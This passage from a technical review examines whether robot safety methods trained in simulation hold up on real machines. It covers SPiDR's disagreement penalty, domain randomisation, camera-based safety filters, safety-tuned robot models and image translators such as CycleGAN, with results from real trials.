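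5. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the penalised cost under the original budget d.

Suppose a car's brakes are stronger in some simulated worlds than in others. While the car coasts, the simulators predict almost the same next speed, so the penalty is close to zero. Under full braking, their predictions differ. At a quarter of the braking force, the differences are a quarter as large, so the variance is a sixteenth. A policy that relies on braking hard at the last moment therefore incurs a larger penalty, and training favours one that slows down early. In a simulated cart balancing a pole, As and colleagues observed a similar pattern. The differences between predictions generally grew with the strength of the action and, when force was applied, peaked near the pole's unstable upright position.

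The main theorem guarantees that the real cost stays within d if some policy can meet the penalised budget, L is finite, and the penalty is at least as large as the true worst-case error term. A separate result justifies basing the penalty on disagreement between simulators, by showing that a suitable multiple of v, plus some leftover terms, is at least as large as the true error with high probability. This result requires reality to be close to the blend of the simulated worlds, in a sense that rules out any real outcome the blend could never produce. It also requires the predictions to have some minimum spread. Without that spread, the simulators could all leave out the same effect and agree on a wrong prediction, and the penalty would be zero.

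The theorem does not give engineers a value for λ, so the recommended procedure is to estimate the size of v in simulation, start on the real machine with a large λ, and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting λ is large enough, the first real run is safe, and later runs are used to improve performance. How large it must be depends on how much the engineers trust their simulator.

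### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles and staying inside a rectangular arena. Hitting an obstacle incurred a higher cost at higher speed. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, which had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint moved beyond 75% of its limit, because excessive motion can make the legs collide and damage the robot. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

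On both machines, ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it in reality. SPiDR stayed within the limit in reality, and did so again on the quadruped with a different learning algorithm. Its extra caution did not hurt performance much. The quadruped followed commands about as well as with ordinary randomisation, and the car did better, because the ordinary policies often drove too fast and overshot the goal.

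Simpler fixes did not work as well. On the real car, training with a stricter limit brought the policy closer to meeting the original limit, but not within it. Even a training limit of zero was not enough, because the algorithm then failed to find a policy that met it. In a simulated version of the car task with more realistic tyre and motor physics, widening the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not stop ordinary randomisation from breaking the limit. Randomisation itself was probably still useful. RAMU, an earlier method that guards against model error but trains in only one simulated world, followed the commands in about 12% of its trials on the quadruped and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials.

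This is direct evidence that a safety limit can still be respected after the move to a real machine, though only for small robots and quantities that are easy to measure. Joint angles can be measured at every step, so ten trials yield a lot of data about them, but they would reveal very little about a collision that happens once in a hundred runs.

These experiments also varied physics and used no images. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and the quadruped's joint sensors measured its cost. In SPiDR's one vision test, a policy had to swing up a pole on a cart using three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The policy stayed within its cost budget when the physics changed, but both training and testing took place in simulation.

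In that test the algorithm still computed its penalty from the true state, which the policy could not observe. A penalty computed this way misses differences that affect only the camera image. Two simulated worlds that differ only in the position of the sun predict the same next state for the same action, so their disagreement is zero. The glare that causes the car in the earlier example to brake at 24 m would therefore add nothing to its penalised cost. A penalty for visual differences would have to measure something else, such as how much the policy's action changes when only the lighting changes, and the existing guarantee does not cover such a penalty.

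### What tests with real cameras measured

Studies of visual randomisation mostly measure accuracy or task success. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) trained networks on rendered images of simple objects and measured how accurately the networks located those objects in real photographs. With the crudest rendering, the average sideways error was 4.37 cm. Adding directional lights cut it to 1.44 cm, and better shadows and smoother edges eventually brought it to 0.53 cm. Errors in distance from the camera, which would matter most for braking, were still 2.38 cm at best.

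In a harder test with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter, networks trained with both random textures and irrelevant objects did best. They still failed when another object had the same colour as the target. They also performed poorly in very cluttered or dark scenes, and clutter and darkness are common in places where robots might hurt someone.

Sadeghi and Levine used 620 real corridor images to test networks that marked free space. The network trained on crude but varied corridors beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a corridor in one of the test buildings. This seems to conflict with Alghonaim and Johns's results, but they varied the camera and colours at every level of quality, whereas the realistic corridor was a single fixed environment. Realism appears to help when combined with variation, but to be a poor replacement for variation.

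Domain randomisation can greatly improve task success in closed loop. Garcia and colleagues trained policies in simulation for seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and straightening a rope, and ran each task 20 times on a real robot arm. Policies trained with only simple image distortions, such as changes in brightness, failed every time. Random textures raised the average to 11.3 successes out of 20, random lighting and object colours to 14.0, and small camera changes to 18.6. Some of the remaining failures came from physics. For example, a nut slipped in the gripper because real friction was lower than in simulation.

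The team then changed the real scene for the stacking task and compared three policies: one trained on randomised simulation, one trained on 150 real demonstrations, and one trained on both.

| Real scene | Randomised simulation | Real demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Patterned tablecloth | 20/20 | 1/20 | 20/20 |
| Dim light | 19/20 | 17/20 | 20/20 |
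| Coloured lights | 16/20 | 14/20 | 17/20 |
| Different cube colours | 18/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 |
| Moved cameras | 11/20 | 8/20 | 12/20 |

Training in randomised simulation produced a more robust policy than training on a small amount of real data, especially with the tablecloth. But the ten-worlds problem appears here too. The simulation-trained policy averaged 17.3 successes out of 20, which would meet a requirement of 16 on average. With the cameras moved, it managed only 11, even though it had trained with random camera positions.

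Some evidence for visual randomisation is less informative about real-world performance than it looks. *VLK* (2026) reports that randomising lighting and camera settings raised a humanoid robot's walking success from 41% to 90%. The test took place in a simulator and also varied lighting and camera settings, so it shows that the policy coped with the kinds of change it had trained on. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) compared training recipes for opening doors, using unfamiliar visual features in the tests. Success was 5–20% with no visual randomisation, 65.8–70% with plain random colours and lighting, and 81–86% with a large library of realistic materials.

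For driving, Duckietown's *Enhancing Visual Domain Randomization with Real Images for Sim-to-Real Transfer* describes lane-following tests on a small vehicle. The researchers concluded that some visual randomisation was necessary for success in reality. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) ran the largest road test, reported in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, using ten models on a full-size car in more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h. The policies trained entirely in simulation, although a separate network that labelled the road in each image had also trained on real pictures. The model with the least visual randomisation performed worst of the ten. It had trained with one weather setting, low-quality graphics and no image distortions.

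The score in those drives was the share of the distance the car covered without its safety driver taking over. The driver had instructions to intervene in any potentially risky situation, so the score is related to safety, but it does not distinguish a prevented crash from a cautious intervention. Some interventions were unavoidable because the policies had trained on empty roads. Among the models that drove reasonably well, simulation scores predicted road scores poorly.

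Randomising the car's physics did not help. Two models trained with varying speed, steering response and delay drove poorly, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests that the model with memory should do better, but it assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which real training may not do.

None of these camera studies sets a limit on collisions in advance and then checks it on the real machine. Few studies of visual randomisation even count real collisions, but Sadeghi and Levine do. Their drone collided six times in 164 m in a corridor about 3 m wide in Berkeley's Cory Hall. It collided four times in 55 m in another building, where the corridor was about 2 m wide, with glossy walls and stronger air currents. A simpler controller collided 13 times in the first corridor and seven times in the second, over similar distances.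 Both controllers had trained on randomised images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation.

The drone collided far more often in the real building than in simulation. In a digital reconstruction of a Cory Hall corridor, about 40% of its flights covered 1.2 km without a collision. The real drone averaged 27 m between collisions in the same building, and at that rate almost no flight would reach 1.2 km. The routes were not matched, and air currents disturbed the real drone while the simulated one flew at a fixed speed, so the difference cannot be attributed to vision alone. Still, anyone relying on the simulated flights would have badly underestimated the risk of collision.

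In one real crash with a more clearly visual cause, the drone flew into a glass door that reflected the corridor. The training corridors had contained nothing similar. A decade later, *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports ten real trials of a small wheeled robot that steered by camera after training in simulation. It reached its goal in 60% of the indoor trials and 40% of the outdoor ones. Most failures were collisions with obstacles unlike those in training, including a low kerb. Adding glass doors and kerbs to the simulators would probably reduce both kinds of crash, but engineers would have to anticipate these obstacles.

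## Do safety-tuned robot models and safety filters trained in simulation hold up with real cameras?

SPiDR kept real machines within a safety limit, but those machines did not steer by camera. Other researchers have tried to learn safe behaviour from camera images, either by training a safety filter that corrects a separate policy's actions or by retraining the policy to keep a safety cost low. In real trials, one camera-based filter prevented nearly two-thirds of a wheeled robot's collisions, and another prevented about half of a robot hand's drops. The hand study traced a good part of its remaining failures to the camera.

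### How a network learns to foresee failure

A safety filter has to detect danger while there is still time to act. A simulator records the true position of every object, so it can label each rendered image as a failure or not. But these labels miss failures that haven't happened yet and can no longer be avoided. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away has not crashed, but it needs 25 m to stop.

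Control theory has two standard tools for such cases. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that turns negative when the machine fails. The *reachability value*

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. For the braking car described earlier, V is the spare distance that its monitor computed. A filter can leave the policy alone until V is close to zero and then take over completely.

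A *control barrier function* b(s) is positive in safe states and zero at their edge, and the filter accepts only actions for which

db/dt ≥ −αb

so b may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. This makes the filter act earlier and more gently. Suppose b is the car's spare distance, α is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The filter then demands no braking until the spare distance falls to 20 m. It demands 4 m/s² at 10 m and the full 8 m/s² at zero.

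Both tools need the true state, which a camera does not supply. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, trained networks to estimate the reachability value from images and the machine's readings of its own motion. They recorded 2,000 to 3,000 simulated episodes per task and took the failure labels from the simulator. Where it supplied a true distance, they used that as ℓ. Where it reported only contact, they first trained a network to recognise failure in an image and used its output. Another network, Q, then learned the value of taking action a after image o, by repeatedly moving its prediction towards

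(1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ ℓ, max over a′ of Q(o′, a′) }

where o′ is the next image and γ is slightly below 1. Because of the minimum, low values spread backwards in time. If every action available at the next image leads to a crash, the value of the current action drops too, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In use, the filter passes the proposed action if its Q is high enough and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

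In a simple simulated driving task with an overhead camera, one of these filters cut the average number of failed states per episode from 8.2 to 0.6, and the car still reached its goal 98% of the time. In a harder task with an onboard camera, the same design cut failed states from 61 to 31, but the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal fell from 100% to 26%. Tabbara and colleagues consider such filters suitable for real-world deployment because they are small and can run 50 times a second, but the team tested them only on simulated images.

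### A colour-camera filter among pedestrians

The filter by Yoo and colleagues did run on a real robot. It learned to copy the decisions of a conventional filter instead of learning a value. The conventional filter, called the *teacher*, used a control barrier function and the simulator's true positions to compute the smallest change that would make a proposed action safe. The *student*, a neural network, learned to produce the same corrected action from three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

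The student cannot copy decisions based on things absent from its images, so the teacher ignored any person who did not appear in the three images and kept an extra margin in case someone had changed speed since they were last in view. Without that margin, the share of simulated runs in which the student's robot hit a person rose from 10.8% to 15.3%. Most proposed actions need no correction, so a network can also score well by approving everything. To prevent this, the team labelled each recorded situation with the teacher's response to many alternative actions, and made the network predict whether a person was in view.

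The team trained one student each for an outdoor area, a lobby and a library. The training images came from photorealistic replicas of these places, built from camera footage, with simulated people walking through them. Three navigation policies supplied the proposed actions. The simulation results below are averages over 900 runs per filter. SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF are earlier filters that compute safety from a 3D model of the scene.

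| Filter | Collision-free in simulation | Collision-free in reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 39/90 (43%) |
| NeRF-CBF | 66% | not run |
| SAFER-Splat | 73% | not run |
| Student | 86% | 71/90 (79%) |
| Teacher | 91% | not run |

The two earlier filters received the person's true position, but they were designed for static scenes and do not account for how fast the person is moving, so their lower scores are unsurprising.

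Five people who did not appear in the training data walked around the real robot. The student cut collisions with people from 29 to 10 and collisions with fixed obstacles from 22 to 9. The robot reached its goal in 62 runs instead of 37, but ran out of time in nine instead of two. The student reduced total collisions by 70% in simulation and 63% on the real robot, which suggests that most of the benefit survived, although the runs were not matched.

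Each student had trained in a replica of the place where it was tested, so the result does not show whether the filter works in unfamiliar places. Yoo and colleagues leave that to future work. The robot still collided in about one in five real runs. The mathematical guarantee of a control barrier function applies to a filter that knows the true state, so it does not cover the student, which only imitates such a filter. Even the teacher, whose view was limited to what the camera could see, failed to prevent collisions in 9% of simulated runs.

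### A robot hand and a wineglass

The pedestrian trials do not show how many of the remaining collisions the camera caused. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, came closer to isolating the camera's effect by running the same tasks with and without one. A 16-joint robot hand had to move an object to a series of target positions and angles without dropping it. One version of the policy received the object's true position from a motion-capture system. The other received only depth images, which record the distance to each point, from a camera on the wrist. The team trained both versions in simulation, adding random noise, missing pixels and camera shifts to the depth images.

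The filter adds a correction δ to the policy's 16 joint commands. For every step in which the object stays in the hand, it earns a reward of

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖² / 16)

so it learns to prevent drops with the smallest corrections it can. The setting w controls how much large corrections cost, and an operator can change it without retraining. In simulated tests with a rubber duck, this filter did better than filters based on the reachability value. At similar drop rates of 4.5% and 4.8%, the hand reached 91% of its targets with this filter and 82% with the best-matched alternative. Chuang and colleagues suggest a reason. An object in an apparently firm grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement, so small corrections at every step may work better than waiting for a warning.

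On the real hand, the team attempted 4,800 targets over 13.3 hours. The table gives the number of drops in 300 attempts.

| Object | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Camera, no filter | Camera, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 4 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 | 1 | 51 | 40 |

With motion capture, the real hand did about as well as the simulated one or better, so errors in the simulated physics cannot have mattered much. With the camera, performance still transferred well for the lightbulb and the duck. But the hand reached only 54% of its targets with the knife, compared with 90% in simulation, and 50% with the wineglass, compared with 84%.

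To test whether the camera caused the problem, the team replayed recorded images through the policy's network, which also estimates the object's position and angle, and compared these estimates with motion capture. For the lightbulb and the duck, the median errors were within about 1 mm and 1° of those in simulation. The estimated angle was more than 45° off in 22% of real steps for the knife and 21% for the wineglass, compared with 5% and 0.1% in simulation. Transparency is unlikely to explain the wineglass errors, because the wineglass was a 3D-printed plastic copy.

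Errors like these can harm a filter more than a poor median would suggest, because the median describes a typical frame, in which the object is not about to fall and the filter has little to do. Up to half of all frames could contain very large errors without changing the median. The task also tolerates more errors than the safety requirement does, because a policy that misreads one frame in five can still succeed on the other four but cannot undo a drop. The hand had ten seconds, or 200 control steps, to reach each target, and it only had to be in position at one step.

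As with the braking car, persistent errors would do more harm than scattered ones. If the bad readings cluster in particular grasps, such as those where the fingers hide the stem of the glass, the filter could be wrong for as long as the grasp lasts. The published percentages do not show whether the bad readings cluster.

Large errors do not explain the difference between the two objects either, since the knife and the wineglass had almost the same share of them. The filter prevented 18 of the knife's 22 drops but only 11 of the wineglass's 51. One possible reason is that large errors with the knife also occurred in simulation, so its filter could learn to handle them, whereas the wineglass's filter would have encountered almost none in training. This is a conjecture, because the position estimates came from the policy's network and the filter has its own network. The wineglass's median position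 error also grew, from 10 mm to 16.5 mm.

The filter could also hinder the task in situations unlike its training. When the team mounted the hand on a moving arm to pick up a duck and set it upright, the hand succeeded in seven of ten trials without the filter and three of ten with it.

### Robot models trained to avoid collisions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually judge these models by how often they complete the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also checked simulated runs for unsafe behaviour, such as contact forces above 200 newtons or pushing an object unrelated to the task more than 5 mm. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, but broke at least one safety rule in 18–28%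 of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs were unsafe. A pilot with a real SO-101 robot arm, scored from video, also found runs that completed the task unsafely.

SafeVLA, a training method that Borong Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this by safety-tuning the model. It uses the cost budget described earlier, C ≤ d. During training, the model maximises

reward − λC

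and the weight λ rises when the measured cost exceeds d and falls when it does not. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, compared SafeVLA with ordinary training in simulated homes. It lowered the average cost per run from 13.2 to 1.8 in navigation, but only from 14.1 to 9.0 when the robot also had to fetch an object.

Tayal and Nambi argue that a single weight λ makes a model too cautious in safe situations and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Their method learns a reachability value from images. Where that value is well above zero, the model trains only for the task, and elsewhere it trains only to return to safety. Across five simulated environments, with 200 test runs in each, its safety costs averaged about 47% lower than SafeVLA's based on the individual results, though the paper's summary gives 57%. They did not test it on real robots, but name that as a next step.

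One study's tests with altered colours and lighting give some idea of how a real camera might affect safety. When the lighting changed in a simulated navigation task, SafeVLA's rate of safe success fell only from 34% to 30%, but its average safety cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7. The safety cost of the study's own method fell slightly under the new lighting, but rose from 6.9 to 10.7 when the colours changed as well. A steady success rate after a change of camera is therefore weak evidence that the robot is still as safe.

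*SafeDojo* (2026) includes trials on real robot arms. The policy is trained inside a video model, a network that predicts the frames that would follow a series of actions. For each situation, the policy proposes 16 action sequences. One network scores progress in the predicted video, another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step, and a weight like SafeVLA's balances the two. All the collision examples came from simulation, but the models also received 50 real, collision-free demonstrations of each task, so these trials do not test a policy trained on simulated images alone.

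The real tests used Franka arms and five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with a box in the way. Each method had ten attempts at each task.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10/50 | 5/50 |
| AEGIS, a geometric safety filter | 9/50 | 8/50 |
| SafeVLA | 20/50 | 18/50 |
| WoVR, trained only for task success | 33/50 | 11/50 |
| *SafeDojo* | 38/50 | 35/50 |

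The most informative comparison is with WoVR, which also trains inside a video model but has no safety cost. WoVR completed almost as many tasks as *SafeDojo*, but it touched the box in two-thirds of its successes, compared with three of 38 for *SafeDojo*. The safety-tuned model evidently still benefited on the real arm from what it had learned about collisions in simulation.

The table, however, leaves out collisions in failed attempts, so it does not give a collision rate. The simulated results include those collisions and show a smaller advantage. In the main simulated test, 64% of the original model's runs had no collisions, compared with 71% for SafeVLA and 73% for *SafeDojo*. Much of the improvement in safe success came from completing more tasks. *SafeDojo* also acknowledges that keeping predicted collisions within its limit does not establish that actual collisions are within a limit.

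### Collisions that only the simulator counts

All these methods depend on the simulator to detect collisions, and it can be wrong. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) examined contacts in SafeLIBERO, the benchmark on which *SafeDojo* trained and tested its models. SafeLIBERO's physics engine, MuJoCo, simplifies object shapes to save computation, and the simplified shapes can extend beyond the visible ones. MuJoCo can therefore report a contact between two objects with a clear gap between them.

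When the team checked the collisions recorded by the simulator, 89% were real for an unfiltered model, but only 41% were real for the same model with their safety filter. A cautious robot that passes close to obstacles without touching them triggers more of these false contacts. Counting every recorded contact would overstate the filtered robot's collisions by a factor of about 2.4 and the unfiltered robot's by only 1.1. The simulator also missed some collisions, fewer than one in ten of those the team tracked, in which an obstacle moved but no contact was recorded.

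Correcting the count changed none of the statistically clear differences between methods in the team's results, but contact errors could matter more in training. A network that learns from phantom contacts may keep the robot further from obstacles than necessary, and one that learns from missed contacts may treat a real collision as safe.

### Measured geometry or learned pixels

Wilkinson and colleagues built their filter from a map of the occupied space around a real arm, measured with two lidars and two stereo cameras. The software solves an equation for a function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space, then uses it as the control barrier function for points all over the arm and the object it holds. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23% to 91%, but only to 77% when it left out the held object.

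This approach does not require a network to detect danger in unfamiliar images, and its guarantee covers the whole arm. The guarantee holds only if the map includes every obstacle at its full size or larger, and if the motors follow their commands closely. An obstacle hidden from all the sensors is missing from the map. The software uses an image-recognition network to find the object the arm should pick up, and clears that part of the map so the arm can reach it. A wrong identification could presumably clear a real obstacle from the map. In the hardware demonstrations, the arm avoided clutter, a moving ball and a person reaching into its workspace, but the team reports no collision or success rates for the real arm.

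AEGIS, the filter in the Franka trials, also uses geometry, but it fits a single ellipsoid around the most likely obstacle and protects only the gripper. It still had the highest share of collision-free runs in the main simulated test in *SafeDojo*, at 81.5%, but it scored poorly on safe success because task completion fell from 52% to 32%. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran the same filter, under the name VLSA, with another robot model and gave it the correct identity of each obstacle, task completion rose from 49% to 68%. How a geometric filter affects performance evidently depends on the policy it corrects and on how well it identifies obstacles.

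Filters that learn from pixels can run with a single camera, and they can learn about dangers that a map of occupied space does not contain, such as a wineglass beginning to slip. But like the braking car's monitor, they often share a camera with the policy they are meant to correct. With motion capture, the robot hand's filter prevented two of three wineglass drops. With the wrist camera, the policy dropped the glass far more often, and the filter, using the same images, prevented only about one drop in five. Separate sensors make it less likely that the policy and filter will fail together. A filter could also keep a wider margin to allow for its camera's errors, but engineers would first need a reliable bound on the size of those errors.

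## How do learned image translators connect rendered and real images?

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for real images by varying the rendered ones, whereas an image translator is meant to remove the difference between them. Engineers can use a translator in training to make rendered images look realistic, then discard it before the robot runs. They can also use one in the deployed robot, to make each camera image look rendered before the policy receives it, or in testing, to make the rendered images look realistic while a finished policy drives in the simulator. The translator's errors can therefore affect what the policy learns, the images it receives in operation, or the evidence that it is safe.

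Translators have greatly improved task success. In both training and deployment, they raised the real grasping success of one type of robot arm from 21% to 70%. The trials behind those figures did not count collisions.

### Learning without matching pairs

CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, can learn to translate between rendered and real images from a collection of each, without matching individual images. The more direct method, training on matched pairs, requires a photograph of exactly the same scene as each rendered image. Such photographs are hard to obtain because someone would have to rebuild every simulated scene object by object.

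CycleGAN trains two networks called *generators*. Call them R, which turns a rendered image x into a realistic one, and S, which turns a real photograph y into a rendered-looking one. It also trains two *discriminators*. D_R estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph and not an output of R, and D_S does the same for rendered images and the outputs of S. The *adversarial loss* for R is

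A_R = E[ log D_R(y) ] + E[ log(1 − D_R(R(x))) ]

where E is the average over the training images. Training adjusts D_R to make this number large and R to make it small. If D_R gives a translated image a 10% chance of being real, that image contributes about −0.1. At 90%, it contributes about −2.3, so R lowers the loss by producing images that pass for photographs. A matching loss, A_S, trains S and D_S.

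The adversarial loss compares whole collections, so it does not tie any output to its input. A rendered scene with a pedestrian could become a perfect photograph of an empty road, as long as some other scene gained a pedestrian. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a *cycle-consistency loss*, which requires a round trip through both generators to return the original image:

K = E[ ‖S(R(x)) − x‖ ] + E[ ‖R(S(y)) − y‖ ]

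The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full loss is A_R + A_S + λK, with λ set to 10 in the experiments. If R turned every scene into the same empty road, S could not recover the originals and K would be large.

But the loss K requires only that each generator undo what the other does. Suppose generator R draws every obstacle 10% too large, so that one 27 m away looks about 24.5 m away, and S shrinks it again. The round trip returns almost the original image, so K stays small. The adversarial loss can stay small too, if the real photographs show obstacles slightly closer than the rendered images do. Neither loss includes the obstacle's true size.

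This kind of distortion is less likely in practice than the losses alone would allow. Zhu and colleagues found that their generators handled changes of colour and texture well but had little success with changes of shape, such as turning dogs into cats. Reversible swaps still occurred, however. When turning street photographs into maps that label every pixel, the generator sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings.

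The same task shows that per-pixel accuracy can hide a complete failure. Without the cycle-consistency loss, the generator produced the same map for every photograph, yet it still labelled 53% of pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full CycleGAN. Street scenes presumably have similar enough layouts for one map to fit most of them fairly well. The difference was clearer when accuracy was averaged over object types, so that rare types counted as much as road. The generator without the loss then scored 11%, and the full CycleGAN scored 22%.

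### In training: making rendered images realistic

A translator used only in training adds no software or delay to the robot, but the policy can still learn its errors. Suppose the braking car's network learned to judge distance from images translated by R. The simulator labels an obstacle as 27 m away, but R draws it as it would look at 24.5 m, so the network learns to judge an obstacle that looks like this as 27 m away. On a real road, the car starts braking at 24.5 m, half a metre too late to stop, and hits the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s. More translated images would not help, because they would all pair the same wrong size with the same label.

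Several teams have added losses to keep the parts of the image that matter for the task. Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *RL-CycleGAN*, used the policy's own estimates. Their robot arm chose its movements with a network Q that takes an image and an action and estimates the future reward, which for this arm meant a successful grasp. A rendered image x, its translation R(x) and the round trip S(R(x)) should all show the same scene, so the same action should have the same value in each. Calling the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the extra loss is

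(q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)²

with an equivalent term for each real photograph. The team trained Q and the generators together, then froze R and trained a new policy from scratch on its output.

If R deletes the can that the arm is about to grasp, the value of the action drops and the loss rises. But the loss penalizes only changes that affect the reward. If the reward counts only successful grasps, R could delete a person's hand resting on the edge of the bin without changing any value. To prevent this, the engineers would have to include a penalty in Q for hitting the hand. Q can also minimize the loss by giving every image the same value, which makes Q useless. Rao and colleagues sometimes encountered this problem and recommend monitoring Q's performance during training.

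*RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) compares detected objects instead of action values. A fixed object detector processes each image, its translation, and the translation converted back, and the loss penalises any change in the objects' types, positions or sizes. The same detector was used for three tasks, but it was first trained on 81,000 labelled real images and 625,000 simulated ones.

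Ho and colleagues had real robots try to grasp a specified cup, can or bottle 90 times with each method. Policies trained on untranslated simulated images succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 68% for CycleGAN, 69% for RL-CycleGAN and 80% for RetinaGAN. All three translators clearly helped. RetinaGAN's advantage over RL-CycleGAN is less certain, because two equally good translators would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. RL-CycleGAN had also learned from the task of grasping any object rather than a specified one, which Ho and colleagues suggest may have limited its performance.

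Ho and colleagues did not run real trials of door-opening policies trained with translators that lacked the detection loss, because those translators distorted rooms and doors so badly that the team considered the trials a safety risk. RetinaGAN preserved the doors, although its detector had been trained on recyclable rubbish and confidently recognised only the robot's arm. The team suggests that weak, low-probability detections helped preserve the door frames. If so, the protection was partly luck, and a safety case would need a detector that reliably recognises whatever the robot must avoid.

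### Keeping the camera's viewpoint

Simulators can also supply the exact outline of every object automatically. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (Coholich, Wit and colleagues, 2026) describes MANGO, a translator that uses these outlines to handle changes in camera position. MANGO trains on real photographs from one fixed camera and rendered images from many positions. An ordinary discriminator would memorise the fixed background and push every translated image towards that view. MANGO's discriminator therefore receives only small, randomly rotated patches cut from random places in the image.

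Two further losses act on the generator's internal description of the image. One makes each location in the output resemble the same location in the input more than it resembles other locations. The other uses the simulator's object outlines to make descriptions similar within an object and different between objects.

Coholich and colleagues tested the result on a real robot arm with four tasks, including stacking cups and closing a laptop. They trained every policy on 150 human demonstrations per task, filmed by the fixed camera and a wrist camera, and most policies on additional images as well. The table shows total successes across the four tasks.

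| Additional training images | Camera in its original place | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34/40 | 26/120 |
| Simulation, untranslated | 34/40 | 48/120 |
| Simulation with domain randomisation | 33/40 | 52/120 |
| Simulation translated by MANGO | 33/40 | 63/120 |
| Real photographs redrawn by VISTA | 32/40 | 78/120 |

Much of MANGO's benefit came from the simulated demonstrations themselves, which raised the moved-camera total from 26 to 48 without any translation. Domain randomisation did better than MANGO in two of the four tasks. The best method, VISTA, redraws real photographs from new positions with a much larger pretrained model and uses no simulator. The model's size makes it slow. Coholich and colleagues estimate that it would need 435 hours on a graphics processor to handle a typical set of 180,000 images. MANGO is about 2,700 times faster and would take around ten minutes.

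### Diffusion and video models

The model behind VISTA is a *diffusion model*, the type that now dominates image generation. During training, software adds random noise ε to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image x_t, by minimising

E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖² ]

where ε̂ is its prediction and t is the number of noising steps so far. To create an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

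For translation, engineers also give the network a guide, such as a depth image (*depth map*). This avoids the need for matching pairs, which are scarce. Software estimates a depth map for each real video, and the model learns to recreate the video from its map. After training, the simulator supplies the maps. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) introduced the translator Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which was trained with estimated depth maps for 10 million videos, and outlines or blurred copies for 14 million. *RoboRender* (2026) specialises in robot arms and used about 130,000 real clips for training. Besides depth, its guides include images of the robot alone, which help to keep the arm's movements correct, and the previous frame, which helps to keep long videos consistent.

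The model uses what it learned in training to fill in whatever the guide leaves out, such as colours in a depth map or distances in an edge map. For reproducing edges, where 1 is a perfect match, Cosmos-Transfer2.5 scored 0.49 when guided by edge maps but only 0.19 when guided by depth maps. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, since a realistic brick wall has more edges than a flat rendered one, but the scores don't show whether the model added detail like this or left out something important, such as a kerb.

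Video translators have also helped real robots. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled warehouse robot to navigate by camera. They recorded training runs in a simulated replica of a test facility and used the Cosmos models to make a photorealistic copy of each run. Training on both the original runs and the copies raised success in the real facility from 65.3% to 91.7% across four scenarios. These figures reflect training in the replica as well as the translation, so the translator may account for only part of the gain. The robot's existing lidar-based navigation system still scored 8.3 percentage points higher. Abi Hana and colleagues also measured safety, which is unusual in this field, along with travel time and smoothness of motion.

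### In the deployed machine: making real images look rendered

The translator can also run on the robot, where it works in the opposite direction. The policy trains on ordinary rendered images, and the translator makes each real frame look rendered before the policy receives it. Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018) point out in *VR-Goggles for Robots* that engineers can then adapt the robot to a new building, or to night-time, by collecting about 2,000 images in that setting and training a new translator, without changing the policy.

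Every action now depends on the translator. If S draws obstacles too small, as in the earlier example, a real obstacle 24.5 m away looks 27 m away. Even a policy that judges rendered images perfectly then brakes too late and has the same crash. Engineers can at least record S's output and compare it with the camera image, whereas an error absorbed during training leaves no image to inspect.

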